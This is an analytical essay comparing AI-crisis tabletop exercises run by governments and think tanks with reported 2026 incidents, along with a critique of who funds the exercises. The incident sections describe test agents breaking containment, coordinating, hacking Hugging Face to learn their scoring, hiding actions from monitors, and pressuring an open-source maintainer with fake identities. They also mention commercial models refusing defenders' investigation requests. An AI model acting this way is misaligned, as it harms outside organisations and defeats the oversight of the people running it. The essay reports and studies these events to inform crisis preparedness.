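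The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the general idea, promising more information sharing, risk evaluations and guidance for companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *Trump AI Plan Calls for Cybersecurity Assessments, Threat Info-Sharing*. The White House also ordered a new AI Information-Sharing and Analysis Center within the Department of Homeland Security, which would handle threat intelligence and incident reports about AI systems. This role overlaps heavily with the playbook. An undated news summary, Briefly's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, reported that a memo about the centre was still awaiting a decision and that there was no launch date.

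In November 2025, ten months after CISA published the playbook, CNAS (2025) still listed incident response among the abilities the federal government needed to build. By May 2026, officials were drawing a clearer distinction between information sharing and incident reporting. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe the first as a continuous exchange that helps everyone learn and the second as a formal notice to a government body. The playbook covers incidents but treats telling the government about them as voluntary sharing.

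Other federal exercises have not filled the gap. The Army's session with technology executives, for instance, was about defending military networks. CISA's role is also less certain than in 2024. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency has been missing from public discussion of the new task force.

CISA has continued to improve the reporting channel. In November 2026 it revised its incident form to remove duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to handle first. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) says the changes are also meant to help connect related attacks. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the form now asks for more detail based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The playbook's checklist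 already asked for techniques from that catalogue and from MITRE ATLAS, its counterpart for attacks on AI.

A planned federal rule would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, and SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that the agency expected to finish the rule in September. In November the rule was still waiting for White House review.

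The rule would stop the bank from staying silent about a serious attack, if the bank fell within its scope. But 72 hours is a long time when the attacker is an AI agent. The July attack by AI agents on Taiwan's government took four days, so a victim that noticed it immediately and took the full 72 hours to report it would have done so with one day left. On 3 December, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) covered CISA's latest guidance, which is about containing such intrusions faster. A company has to start containing an intrusion long before its report is due.

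## What did European and Canadian officials learn from their exercises?

CISA's playbook works only if companies choose to tell the government what went wrong. European officials faced a similar problem in three exercises about an AI developer that their own state had funded. They wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis and government experts who could test AI models independently. In Canada, officials and outside experts compared several possible futures instead of simulating one emergency. The organisers concluded that governments should start preparing immediately for the most dangerous scenarios.

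### A national champion in trouble

The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an evidence review whose advisory panel was nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the officials playing the cabinet had to respond. The state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so they could not treat it like any other company. Shamir and colleagues report that acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic consequences of moving against a strategic asset.

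A minister can blame a foreign company when restricting its model, but restricting FlowGPT would mean explaining why the government paid for it, and perhaps why it praised the developer a year earlier. Ministers would be tempted to wait for more evidence, especially since most of it would come from the developer.

But public money can also give a government some control. Shamir and colleagues suggest using funding and procurement to obtain more information from developers. For instance, a grant could require the company to report serious misuse within a day and to let officials test each new model before release. These terms are much easier to get before the company has the money. Once a crisis has started, a threat to withdraw funding may not be credible, because withdrawing it would damage the government's own investment. It would also help if the ministry that funded the company did not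 decide whether to restrict its model.

European governments now have more reason to back companies like this. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models for anyone who wasn't American. The models had been public for only a few days. French and Dutch politicians called for Europe to have its own AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* also argues that Europe needs alternatives because Washington can cut off access on its own, and it mentions the growth of the French company Mistral. This is a good reason to support European developers, but each government that does so moves closer to the position of the FlowGPT players.

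The summary of the exercises combines the results from all three countries. A comparison would be interesting because France already has a national champion in Mistral, so French officials might find it harder than Dutch officials to act against such a company.

### Why did an open-weight rival make things worse?

In turn 1, the government could ask FlowGPT's developer to close criminals' accounts, block certain requests or take the model offline. These measures work because people reach the model through the developer's computers. In turn 2, criminals can run the open-weight rival on their own machines, where they need no account and can often remove the model's safeguards.

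The new model also weakens the case for restricting FlowGPT. Criminals can switch to the rival, while honest customers lose a tool they may be using to find weaknesses in their own networks. FlowGPT's developer could have predicted this in turn 1, and ministers might have dismissed the prediction as lobbying. Restricting FlowGPT early could still be worthwhile if it gave hospitals and power companies a few months to repair their systems, but only if the government made sure they used the time.

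Open models may not be far behind closed ones. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts the best closed model only 3.3 percent ahead of the best open one on the Arena leaderboard. It concludes that a developer's restraint lasts only until open models catch up. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so this doesn't show that open models are nearly as good at hacking. CEPS also cites a figure more relevant to the scenario. AI agents' success rate on the Cybench cybersecurity tasks rose from 5 to 96 percent in about two years.

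Players' ideas for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on vital systems. Simulated attacks would remain useful in turn 2, and defenders could use the rival to carry them out. But national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so the cabinet couldn't tell which systems needed help first. Players therefore wanted governments to review their cyberdefences systematically before a crisis.

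### When does a crime wave become a national crisis?

The players spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. That is understandable in a scenario about criminals, because each attack still looks like ordinary police work even if a country that normally has 10 serious ransomware attacks a week starts having 40. Somebody has to notice the increase, and ministers may then disagree about whether it is a crisis or a temporary rise.

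Shamir and colleagues list agreed thresholds for escalation among the players' priorities. A government could set a threshold for harm, such as 20 hospitals being unable to admit patients. This is easy to measure, but many people will have suffered by the time it is reached. The government could instead set a threshold for what AI models can do, such as breaking into a typical hospital's network without human help. That might give warning before any hospital is attacked, but officials would need a reliable way to test models.

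Requiring proof that AI caused the attacks would be a mistake, because investigators might need weeks to find out and the hospitals need help either way. A fixed number can also be wrong, since 20 small clinics may matter less than one large hospital. A sensible compromise would be a threshold that requires ministers to meet and decide who is in charge, but leaves the next steps to them. Ministers could also meet earlier if something worried them.

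### Testing models and sharing warnings

The FlowGPT cabinet had no trustworthy way to check the model's risks, so it relied on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased assessment. Players wanted governments to have their own technical experts. Some countries are building this capacity. Germany's National Security Council, for example, has announced an AI Security Institute, according to Grimm's *Getting frontier access*.

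Experts also need access to the models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute could test Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, but most governments had no access to it. Negele and colleagues found that awareness of frontier AI was uneven across European governments and that Europe had limited leverage over the AI supply chain. A government can pass a law requiring access to a model built at home, like FlowGPT, but not to one built in California. Testers can download open-weight models as soon as they appear. In turn 2, the government could learn which systems the rival was best at attacking and repair those first.

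In October 2026, Singapore's national security minister, K Shanmugam, said that Singapore and several other countries had approached frontier AI companies about transparency and cooperation on future threats, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). Several countries asking together may get more information than one would alone, but companies can still refuse.

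The players also debated whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. The right answer probably depends on the information. Chatham House recalls that in 2017 a computer worm disrupted hospitals across England and spread to more than 200,000 systems worldwide, until a researcher found a way to switch it off. A discovery like that is worth sharing with everyone, because an infected computer in a hostile country can infect one at home. Details of a weakness that nobody has repaired are more useful to attackers, so the case for keeping them within a small group is stronger. For communication within their own countries, players preferred specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations to a general warning or silence.

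Formal cooperation was too slow to help during the crisis, so players wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly. They also saw the crisis as an opportunity, since it brought attention, money and political will. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly argues that global rules may only become politically feasible after a crisis. If so, diplomats should write the agreements beforehand, even if nobody will sign them yet, because governments won't have the months they need to negotiate the terms once a crisis begins.

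### Canada's five futures

About 30 people attended the Canadian exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Groups spent the day discussing what the world might look like in 2030, rather than responding to a crisis turn by turn.

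*AI National Security Scenarios* builds these futures from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many companies or countries lead the field. Five speeds, two levels of control and three options for the number of leaders give 30 possible combinations. The organisers chose five, mostly extreme ones, because they thought governments tended to neglect such scenarios. "ASI" in the table stands for artificial superintelligence.

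| Future | The world in 2030 | Participants' main worries |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is only slightly better than in 2026, but far more people use it | Criminals with cheap tools; whole sectors relying on the same few systems |
| Precarious Precipice | AI outperforms people at many tasks, and AGI seems one breakthrough away | Job losses; public distrust; people forgetting how to do vital work |
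| Hypercompetition | Rival companies or states each control an ASI | An arms race; an attack based on a misjudgement |
| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only ASI | A nuclear strike to stop it; permanent domination |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody controls the ASI | Human extinction; drastic countermeasures that destroy society |

The report recommends immediate action partly because AGI or superintelligence could arrive within five years, and possibly in one or two. It argues that even a 5 percent chance would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. This is convincing for inexpensive preparation. If a plan costs a few million dollars and could prevent a catastrophe, it is worth making whether the chance is 5 percent or 15. But the argument doesn't justify every measure, because some would be very expensive and some might not work.

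The organisers sort their proposals into "no regrets" policies, which should help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one future. The "no regrets" policies include monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and keeping copies of important information that would survive an internet shutdown. RAND uses "no-regret" for actions to take once a crisis has begun, whereas the Canadian policies cover futures that may never happen.

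Governments would usually start with the "no regrets" policies and only prepare the others. The Canadian report suggests that they may need to implement both kinds as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly. But some of the bets conflict. AI Stall calls for rapid adoption of AI and fewer regulatory obstacles, while Precarious Precipice may require international limits on how much of society's work AI does, so a country could draft both policies but not fully carry them out at the same time.

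The choice of futures also affected the conclusions. Three of the five involve superintelligence, so participants unsurprisingly talked about extinction and global tyranny. The workshop provides evidence that governments lack plans for such futures, but very little evidence about how likely those futures are.

### Comparing futures or playing a crisis

Comparing futures can reveal assumptions that discussing a single crisis would not. One Canadian group discussed an American superintelligence and another discussed a Chinese one. The first group thought the technology might solve many of the world's problems, but also feared nuclear war and a military coup. The second identified no benefits, and some of its members called a Chinese superintelligence "the worst thing that could possibly happen". When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some members replied that Canada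 should hope to be on America's good side. The main difference between the two futures was which country was in control, so much of the participants' optimism seems to have rested on trust in the United States. The groups also had different members, which might explain part of the contrast.

But nobody in Ottawa had to make a decision and face its consequences. The FlowGPT players had to consider standing up to a powerful AI company while the attacks continued and their own money was at stake, which is harder than agreeing that a government should do so. Participants in Ottawa also wanted objective measures of AI progress and planned responses for when it crossed certain thresholds. The European exercises support this, because they show how much time ministers can lose without such measures and plans.

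The two methods also produced advice that seems to conflict. One participant in Ottawa noticed that the riskiest futures were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands, which suggests spreading control more widely. In the European exercises, the crisis became harder to manage because anyone could have the model. Both can be right, because a single company with a superintelligence might dominate everyone else, while a million people with a powerful hacking tool will include some criminals. Several developers that governments can hold responsible would probably be safer than a single developer or unrestricted access, though governments would still have to prevent the models from leaking.

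Other organisations have used the Canadian approach to test policies. The Centre for Future Generations, another Brussels think tank, checked its recommendations for Europe against five AI futures. One of its proposals was to hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay, which would also have helped the FlowGPT cabinet. In Britain, the Government Office for Science has published five scenarios to help officials make policy more robust (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). A government could combine the methods by choosing a policy that looks good in several futures and then running a crisis exercise in which ministers have to use it.

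### The G7 and Singapore

International bodies are only beginning to rehearse AI crises publicly. On 16 October 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 group of large advanced economies intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks in finance. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that officials had not set a date. Sellers' *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (2026) reports that the ministers approved the drills. The official statement, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, was vaguer and said that ministers discussed how frontier AI affects cyber risks in finance and how to strengthen their collective preparation.

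The G7's Cyber Expert Group has some experience to build on. The Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) announced that the group had completed an exercise on 18 May to strengthen the financial sector's resilience. EconoTimes describes the scenario as a large cyberattack across G7 members. Adding AI to the scenario would make the problem more urgent, because attackers could exploit a newly found weakness sooner and reach many banks through a shared supplier. Canada, France and Germany belong to the G7, so the new drills could show whether their governments can agree on a joint response as quickly as the FlowGPT players wanted.

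Singapore has run a more technical exercise. In November 2026, its annual exercise for defenders of critical infrastructure included AI threats for the first time, according to *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time* (Kong, 2026). The defenders faced hundreds of AI agents that could take over a simulated computer network within hours, and the exercise also featured AI tools to help them prepare. Unlike a tabletop discussion, this kind of exercise can measure how long defenders keep the agents out. It is less useful for finding out whether a minister would let them disconnect a power company while the agents were still spreading.

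## How did the real incidents of 2026 compare with the rehearsals?

The real AI incidents of 2026 did far less damage than the rehearsed ones, and the people responsible were often slow to realise what was happening. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own tests that month. In October, the maintainers of the programming language PHP rushed to fix flaws that researchers had found with AI. Exercise designers correctly expected that victims would struggle to identify an attacker and would need AI to defend themselves. But they mostly assumed that governments would learn of an incident early and take charge, which did not happen at Hugging Face.

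### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards disabled to show the models' full abilities. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their work. The attack didn't help them because they had misunderstood the scoring.

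Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and takes it offline |
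| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
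| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25–29 July | OpenAI stops all use of the main model, then finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of AI-based monitoring. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Luck may have helped, because METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July for reasons it could not determine.

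Hugging Face's investigators then had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

The federal government mostly watched the incident. Hugging Face had already called the FBI when OpenAI told it about the agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident, according to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026). The National (2026) reported that day that it was unclear whether anyone had notified the White House or the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity. On 31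 July, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in late August, and other states asked OpenAI to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Johnson's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump was still defending that approach in September.

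### When did OpenAI find out?

CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), published before OpenAI's technical report, said that OpenAI apparently learned of the break-in about a week late, when Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI's dates show a somewhat longer delay. The company made the connection four days after that announcement, which was seven days after the attack ended and nine days after it began. The agents had been back on the internet for 12 days.

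METR can't confirm when OpenAI found out, because OpenAI's internal investigation was outside the scope of METR's review. Reuters' sources give a similar account, saying staff found clues in OpenAI's logs on the weekend of 18–19 July. They date the first contact between the companies to around 20 July, while OpenAI reports contacting Hugging Face on the 17th. Both dates could be right if the sources didn't count a customer's question about its data. OpenAI told Reuters that the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them.

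CNAS was therefore roughly right about the break-in, but the larger failure lasted much longer than a week. Some OpenAI staff had seen forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. A simple tabletop exercise inside the company might have exposed this gap by having one team say whom it would tell and another say what it had heard.

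### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given agents internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. Cyber Daily reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

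The worst behaviour came from an agent that tried to slip harmful code into open-source software and invented online identities to pressure the software's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer noticed and refused the code, the Institute for Security and Technology reports.

On 28 July, the institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems and opened an investigation within an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. But the activity had begun three days earlier. The institute published its findings on 4 August. It knew of no real-world harm but called the episode "a serious security incident", Out-Law News reports. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the institute had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

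The institute is part of Britain's science department, so the government was in charge from the beginning, but only because it was running the test that went wrong. A government that runs its own tests can have a conflict of interest, like the ministers in the FlowGPT exercises, though the institute disclosed the problem within a week.

### The PHP repairs

In the October emergency, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to look for flaws in PHP, which an estimated 70 percent of websites use, and found two critical ones. No runaway agents were involved. PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported that month. News of the flaws had leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited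 access to their sites.

By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). PHP's maintainers could write a fix, but each website's operator had to install it. Any role governments played was much less visible.

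The PHP maintainers faced a disclosure problem like the one in RAND's Cyber Surprise, but had less control over it. Giving every site owner the fix would also show attackers where to look, and the leak meant attackers might get a head start.

### Which assumptions held?

RAND's Robot Insurgency opens with 26 deaths, which gives the players an obvious reason to meet. None of the three real events caused known deaths or came close to the exercises in scale. At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. That is serious for the company but wouldn't prompt a cabinet meeting. Some incidents went unnoticed at first. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, the Institute for Security and Technology reports.

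An exercise that opens with deaths therefore skips the stage at which these incidents were easiest to stop. The most important decision in the OpenAI case may have come on 27 June, when on-call staff let the test continue. Presumably without a national security adviser present, they had to decide whether a strange alert justified interrupting work when there was no sign that anyone outside the company was in danger.

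The small scale of the damage is only mildly reassuring. Axios reports that the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and could read credentials for its monitoring tool. These agents were trying to pass a test, and agents with a more harmful aim and the same access could have done much more damage.

Exercises also tend to put the government in charge. Even the Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 exercise, the closest rehearsal for July because it concerned a suspected accident at an AI laboratory, gave officials early intelligence. In July, Hugging Face contained the attack before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, and the two companies worked out the connection together. CNAS points out that the US government has no oversight of models that companies use only internally, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most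 of the damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules may not cover that model either.

Attribution was difficult, as the exercises had assumed, but the clues came in a different order. In Robot Insurgency, players learn last that AI agents carried out the attack. Hugging Face knew this almost immediately but didn't know who owned the agents or whether a person was directing them. It took nine days to find out, not much longer than the week in RAND's script. Hugging Face learned that quickly because OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which recognised two of the credentials as stolen. If the developer had kept poor records or had a strong reason to keep quiet, Hugging Face might not have found out for months.

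Finding out why the agents did it took longer. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over several weeks and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions. Still, the team could read the agents' written reasoning, so it understood their motives much better than the Robot Insurgency players had. Officials would not have that advantage if the agents belonged to an uncooperative foreign company.

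Shutdown worked better than it does in the exercises, but only because the models were still running on OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but couldn't switch off the models behind them. OpenAI could, but it didn't find the last version from that family of models until nine days after linking the agents to the attack. It also paused some of its AI training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In the PHP emergency there was no AI system to shut down, so some site owners restricted their own services. Robot Insurgency players had faced the same dilemma on a much larger scale.

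On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to shut down their most powerful models. They cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example, although *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. The bill would require developers to report only a short list of grave events, and only if they happen outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, so the company might not have had to report the break-in, and the Secretary can't order a shutdown over an incident that nobody has reported.

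Some players in Robot Insurgency expected to need AI for defence, and that assumption held up best. Hugging Face used AI both to detect the attack and to investigate it. The players apparently didn't foresee that a defender's AI might refuse to help. The European exercises had treated an open-weight model mainly as useful to criminals, but in July Hugging Face depended on one. Governments that plan to restrict such models should therefore make sure that defenders can get equally capable help elsewhere before an attack.

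### Rogue agents or poor supervision?

The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the incidents confirmed what its exercises had shown. It places them at Level 2 on a warning scale that runs to Level 5, because agents affected real systems and several warning signs appeared together. CNAS and OpenAI both call the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". On this reading, the exercises were right that agents would act against real organisations without instructions, work together and hide some of what they did, the ideas that had sounded most far-fetched in 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that agents considered telling a human in only six of 1,300 transcripts, and did not do so in any of those six.

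Others think that talk of agents "going rogue" excuses the companies. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that switching off safeguards is a human decision. The law professor Deven Desai argues in Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026) that the phrase wrongly suggests the companies could have done little. He writes that computer scientists have known for decades that software pursuing a goal without clear limits will try whatever works. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs sounded like "101 of agent monitoring". He is not a neutral critic, because OpenAI's agents attacked his company, but OpenAI's technical report supports him. It concludes that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Axios adds that training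 had sometimes rewarded the models for exploiting their surroundings.

Even the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis partly supports the critics. It found that all the incidents happened with some safety filters disabled, no real-time monitoring and a route to the internet. People had chosen or overlooked each of those conditions. The institute's claim that monitoring lags behind AI's abilities also needs qualifying, because OpenAI's tool did raise an alert in June, but the staff who received it misjudged what it meant.

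The events after 5 July are the best evidence that poor supervision was not the only problem. OpenAI had found an intrusion, taken the affected service offline and tightened its controls, but agents were on the internet again the day after testing resumed. A more careful company would probably have stopped the test in June, which would have prevented this break-in. But companies need to test dangerous abilities somewhere, and staff who notice a problem may have only a day before their first repair fails.

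## How do sponsors, player selection and secrecy affect the lessons?

The organisers of each exercise pick the crisis, invite the players and decide what to publish. Donors worried about AI catastrophe fund much of the public work on AGI crises, and their funding probably affects the choice of scenarios more than what players say about them. Two-thirds of the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency were analysts, so what "participants" wanted may not be what officials would want. Secrecy makes it hard to tell how much funding and player selection matter.

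### Who pays?

RAND paid for Robot Insurgency out of its operating income and gifts. Smith and colleagues name eight donors, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

RAND now lists Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Longview and Tallinn among the supporters of the division that runs the exercises. The first two are both tied to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who created Good Ventures and are the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, so the same funder can appear under two names.

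Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023 and links to three others totalling $13.5 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* adds $2.5 million from May 2025, bringing the total to at least $26.5 million. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the money. He divided the 2023 and 2025 gifts among several projects, including a training programme, a China research centre and a fund for research on emerging technology. That fund may have supported the exercises, but the grant descriptions don't mention them, so outsiders can't tell which donor paid for which game.

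RAND as a whole doesn't depend on these donors. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, about 71 percent of its $469.7 million revenue in the 2025 financial year came from the federal government, and about a fifth came from foundations and contributions of all kinds. But RAND says it uses philanthropy for questions that are "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients, and AGI is one of these. If the donors lost interest, RAND would probably run far fewer AGI exercises.

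Similar donors support work elsewhere. Severance and colleagues write that the 2025 Munich exercise on AI and biology would not have been possible without Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for a workshop on AGI and global risk described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026). Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The same funder therefore supports both rehearsals of AI crises and investigations of real ones, so anyone who distrusts it will probably distrust both.

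### Do donors choose the crises?

Critics have mostly raised the funding objection about AI policy work in general. In September 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. He cited Open Philanthropy's gifts and Matheny's appointment to the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, complained of "propaganda money". Much of that money came from effective altruists, many of whom worry about rogue AI. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes a similar complaint about groups that warn about AI.

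The objection, as applied to exercises, is that a donor who thinks rogue AI could end civilisation will pay for exercises about rogue AI. Officials then rehearse that crisis and never a less dramatic one, such as a faulty AI system that stops pension payments to millions of people. After enough of these exercises, rogue AI may seem more likely to them just because they have practised for it.

Cruz's letter wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz did own a stake in Anthropic, and the Washington Examiner reports that he moved it to his charity in 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. But it isn't obvious which scenario an Anthropic shareholder would want officials to play, because strict rules might hurt Anthropic or might hurt its smaller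 rivals more. The donors' beliefs about AI are a better guide to what they would fund than their investments are.

RAND says that donors have "no influence over research findings or recommendations", and that it screens projects for conflicts of interest, discloses its funders and puts its reports through peer review. This reasonably answers the charge that donors dictate conclusions, but it doesn't cover the choice of topic. Smith and colleagues write that the team "chose to lean into" loss of control because the risk could be very large, even though it is unclear how it would arise. No donor would have needed to ask for that focus, as donors may give to researchers who already share their concerns.

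Peer review doesn't solve this problem either. The two reviewers Smith and colleagues thank also work at RAND. They could catch a claim that the session notes don't support, but they would be less likely to ask whether RAND should have played a different crisis.

Some evidence also counts against a strong version of the objection. In *Two Moonshots*, players often recommended more investment in AI and looser energy rules, which a donor hoping to slow AI down is unlikely to want publicised. Scenarios developed with a government partner can also be extreme. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios*, and three of the five scenarios involved superintelligence.

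Government sponsors also have blind spots. CISA's exercises led to a playbook that covered attacks on AI systems but had no procedure for a system that misbehaves without an attacker. RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology used philanthropic money to rehearse responses to uncontrolled AI in 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. For that problem, the exercises funded by donors worried about AI were more useful than CISA's.

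Organisers could make their choices easier to judge by publishing the scenarios they considered and rejected. They could also look for a sponsor who fears that governments will overreact to AI risks. Such a sponsor might pay for a game in which the government shuts down an AI model over a false alarm and hospitals that rely on it can't schedule operations.

### Who was in the room?

For Robot Insurgency, RAND first looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then for agencies with national security duties that AGI might affect. It added people whom invitees or its own AI experts recommended, along with policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This method finds knowledgeable players quickly, but people who think AGI is hype are less likely to be recommended or to give up two hours for the game.

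Smith and colleagues give the number of players of each type. "Principals" here are senior figures, such as former deputy secretaries.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
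| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. Run 4 had no analysts, while run 3 had one official and 11 analysts, most of them junior. The report's text makes the players sound more senior than its table does. The text describes two groups with current or former principals and two mixed groups that included former principals, but the table shows none in run 3.

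This matters when a report says what "participants" wanted. If every analyst asked for something and every official thought it was a bad idea, the report could still correctly say that two-thirds of participants wanted it. Smith and colleagues often count runs instead, which is more informative. All four groups wanted a back channel to China, including one made up of officials and one made up mostly of junior analysts, which is better evidence than agreement among four similar groups.

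A point that came up in only two runs is harder to interpret. Two groups discussed how the public would react, but Smith and colleagues don't say which. The players would have been mostly analysts (23 of 26) if these were runs 1 and 3, but mostly officials (14 of 24) if they were runs 2 and 4.

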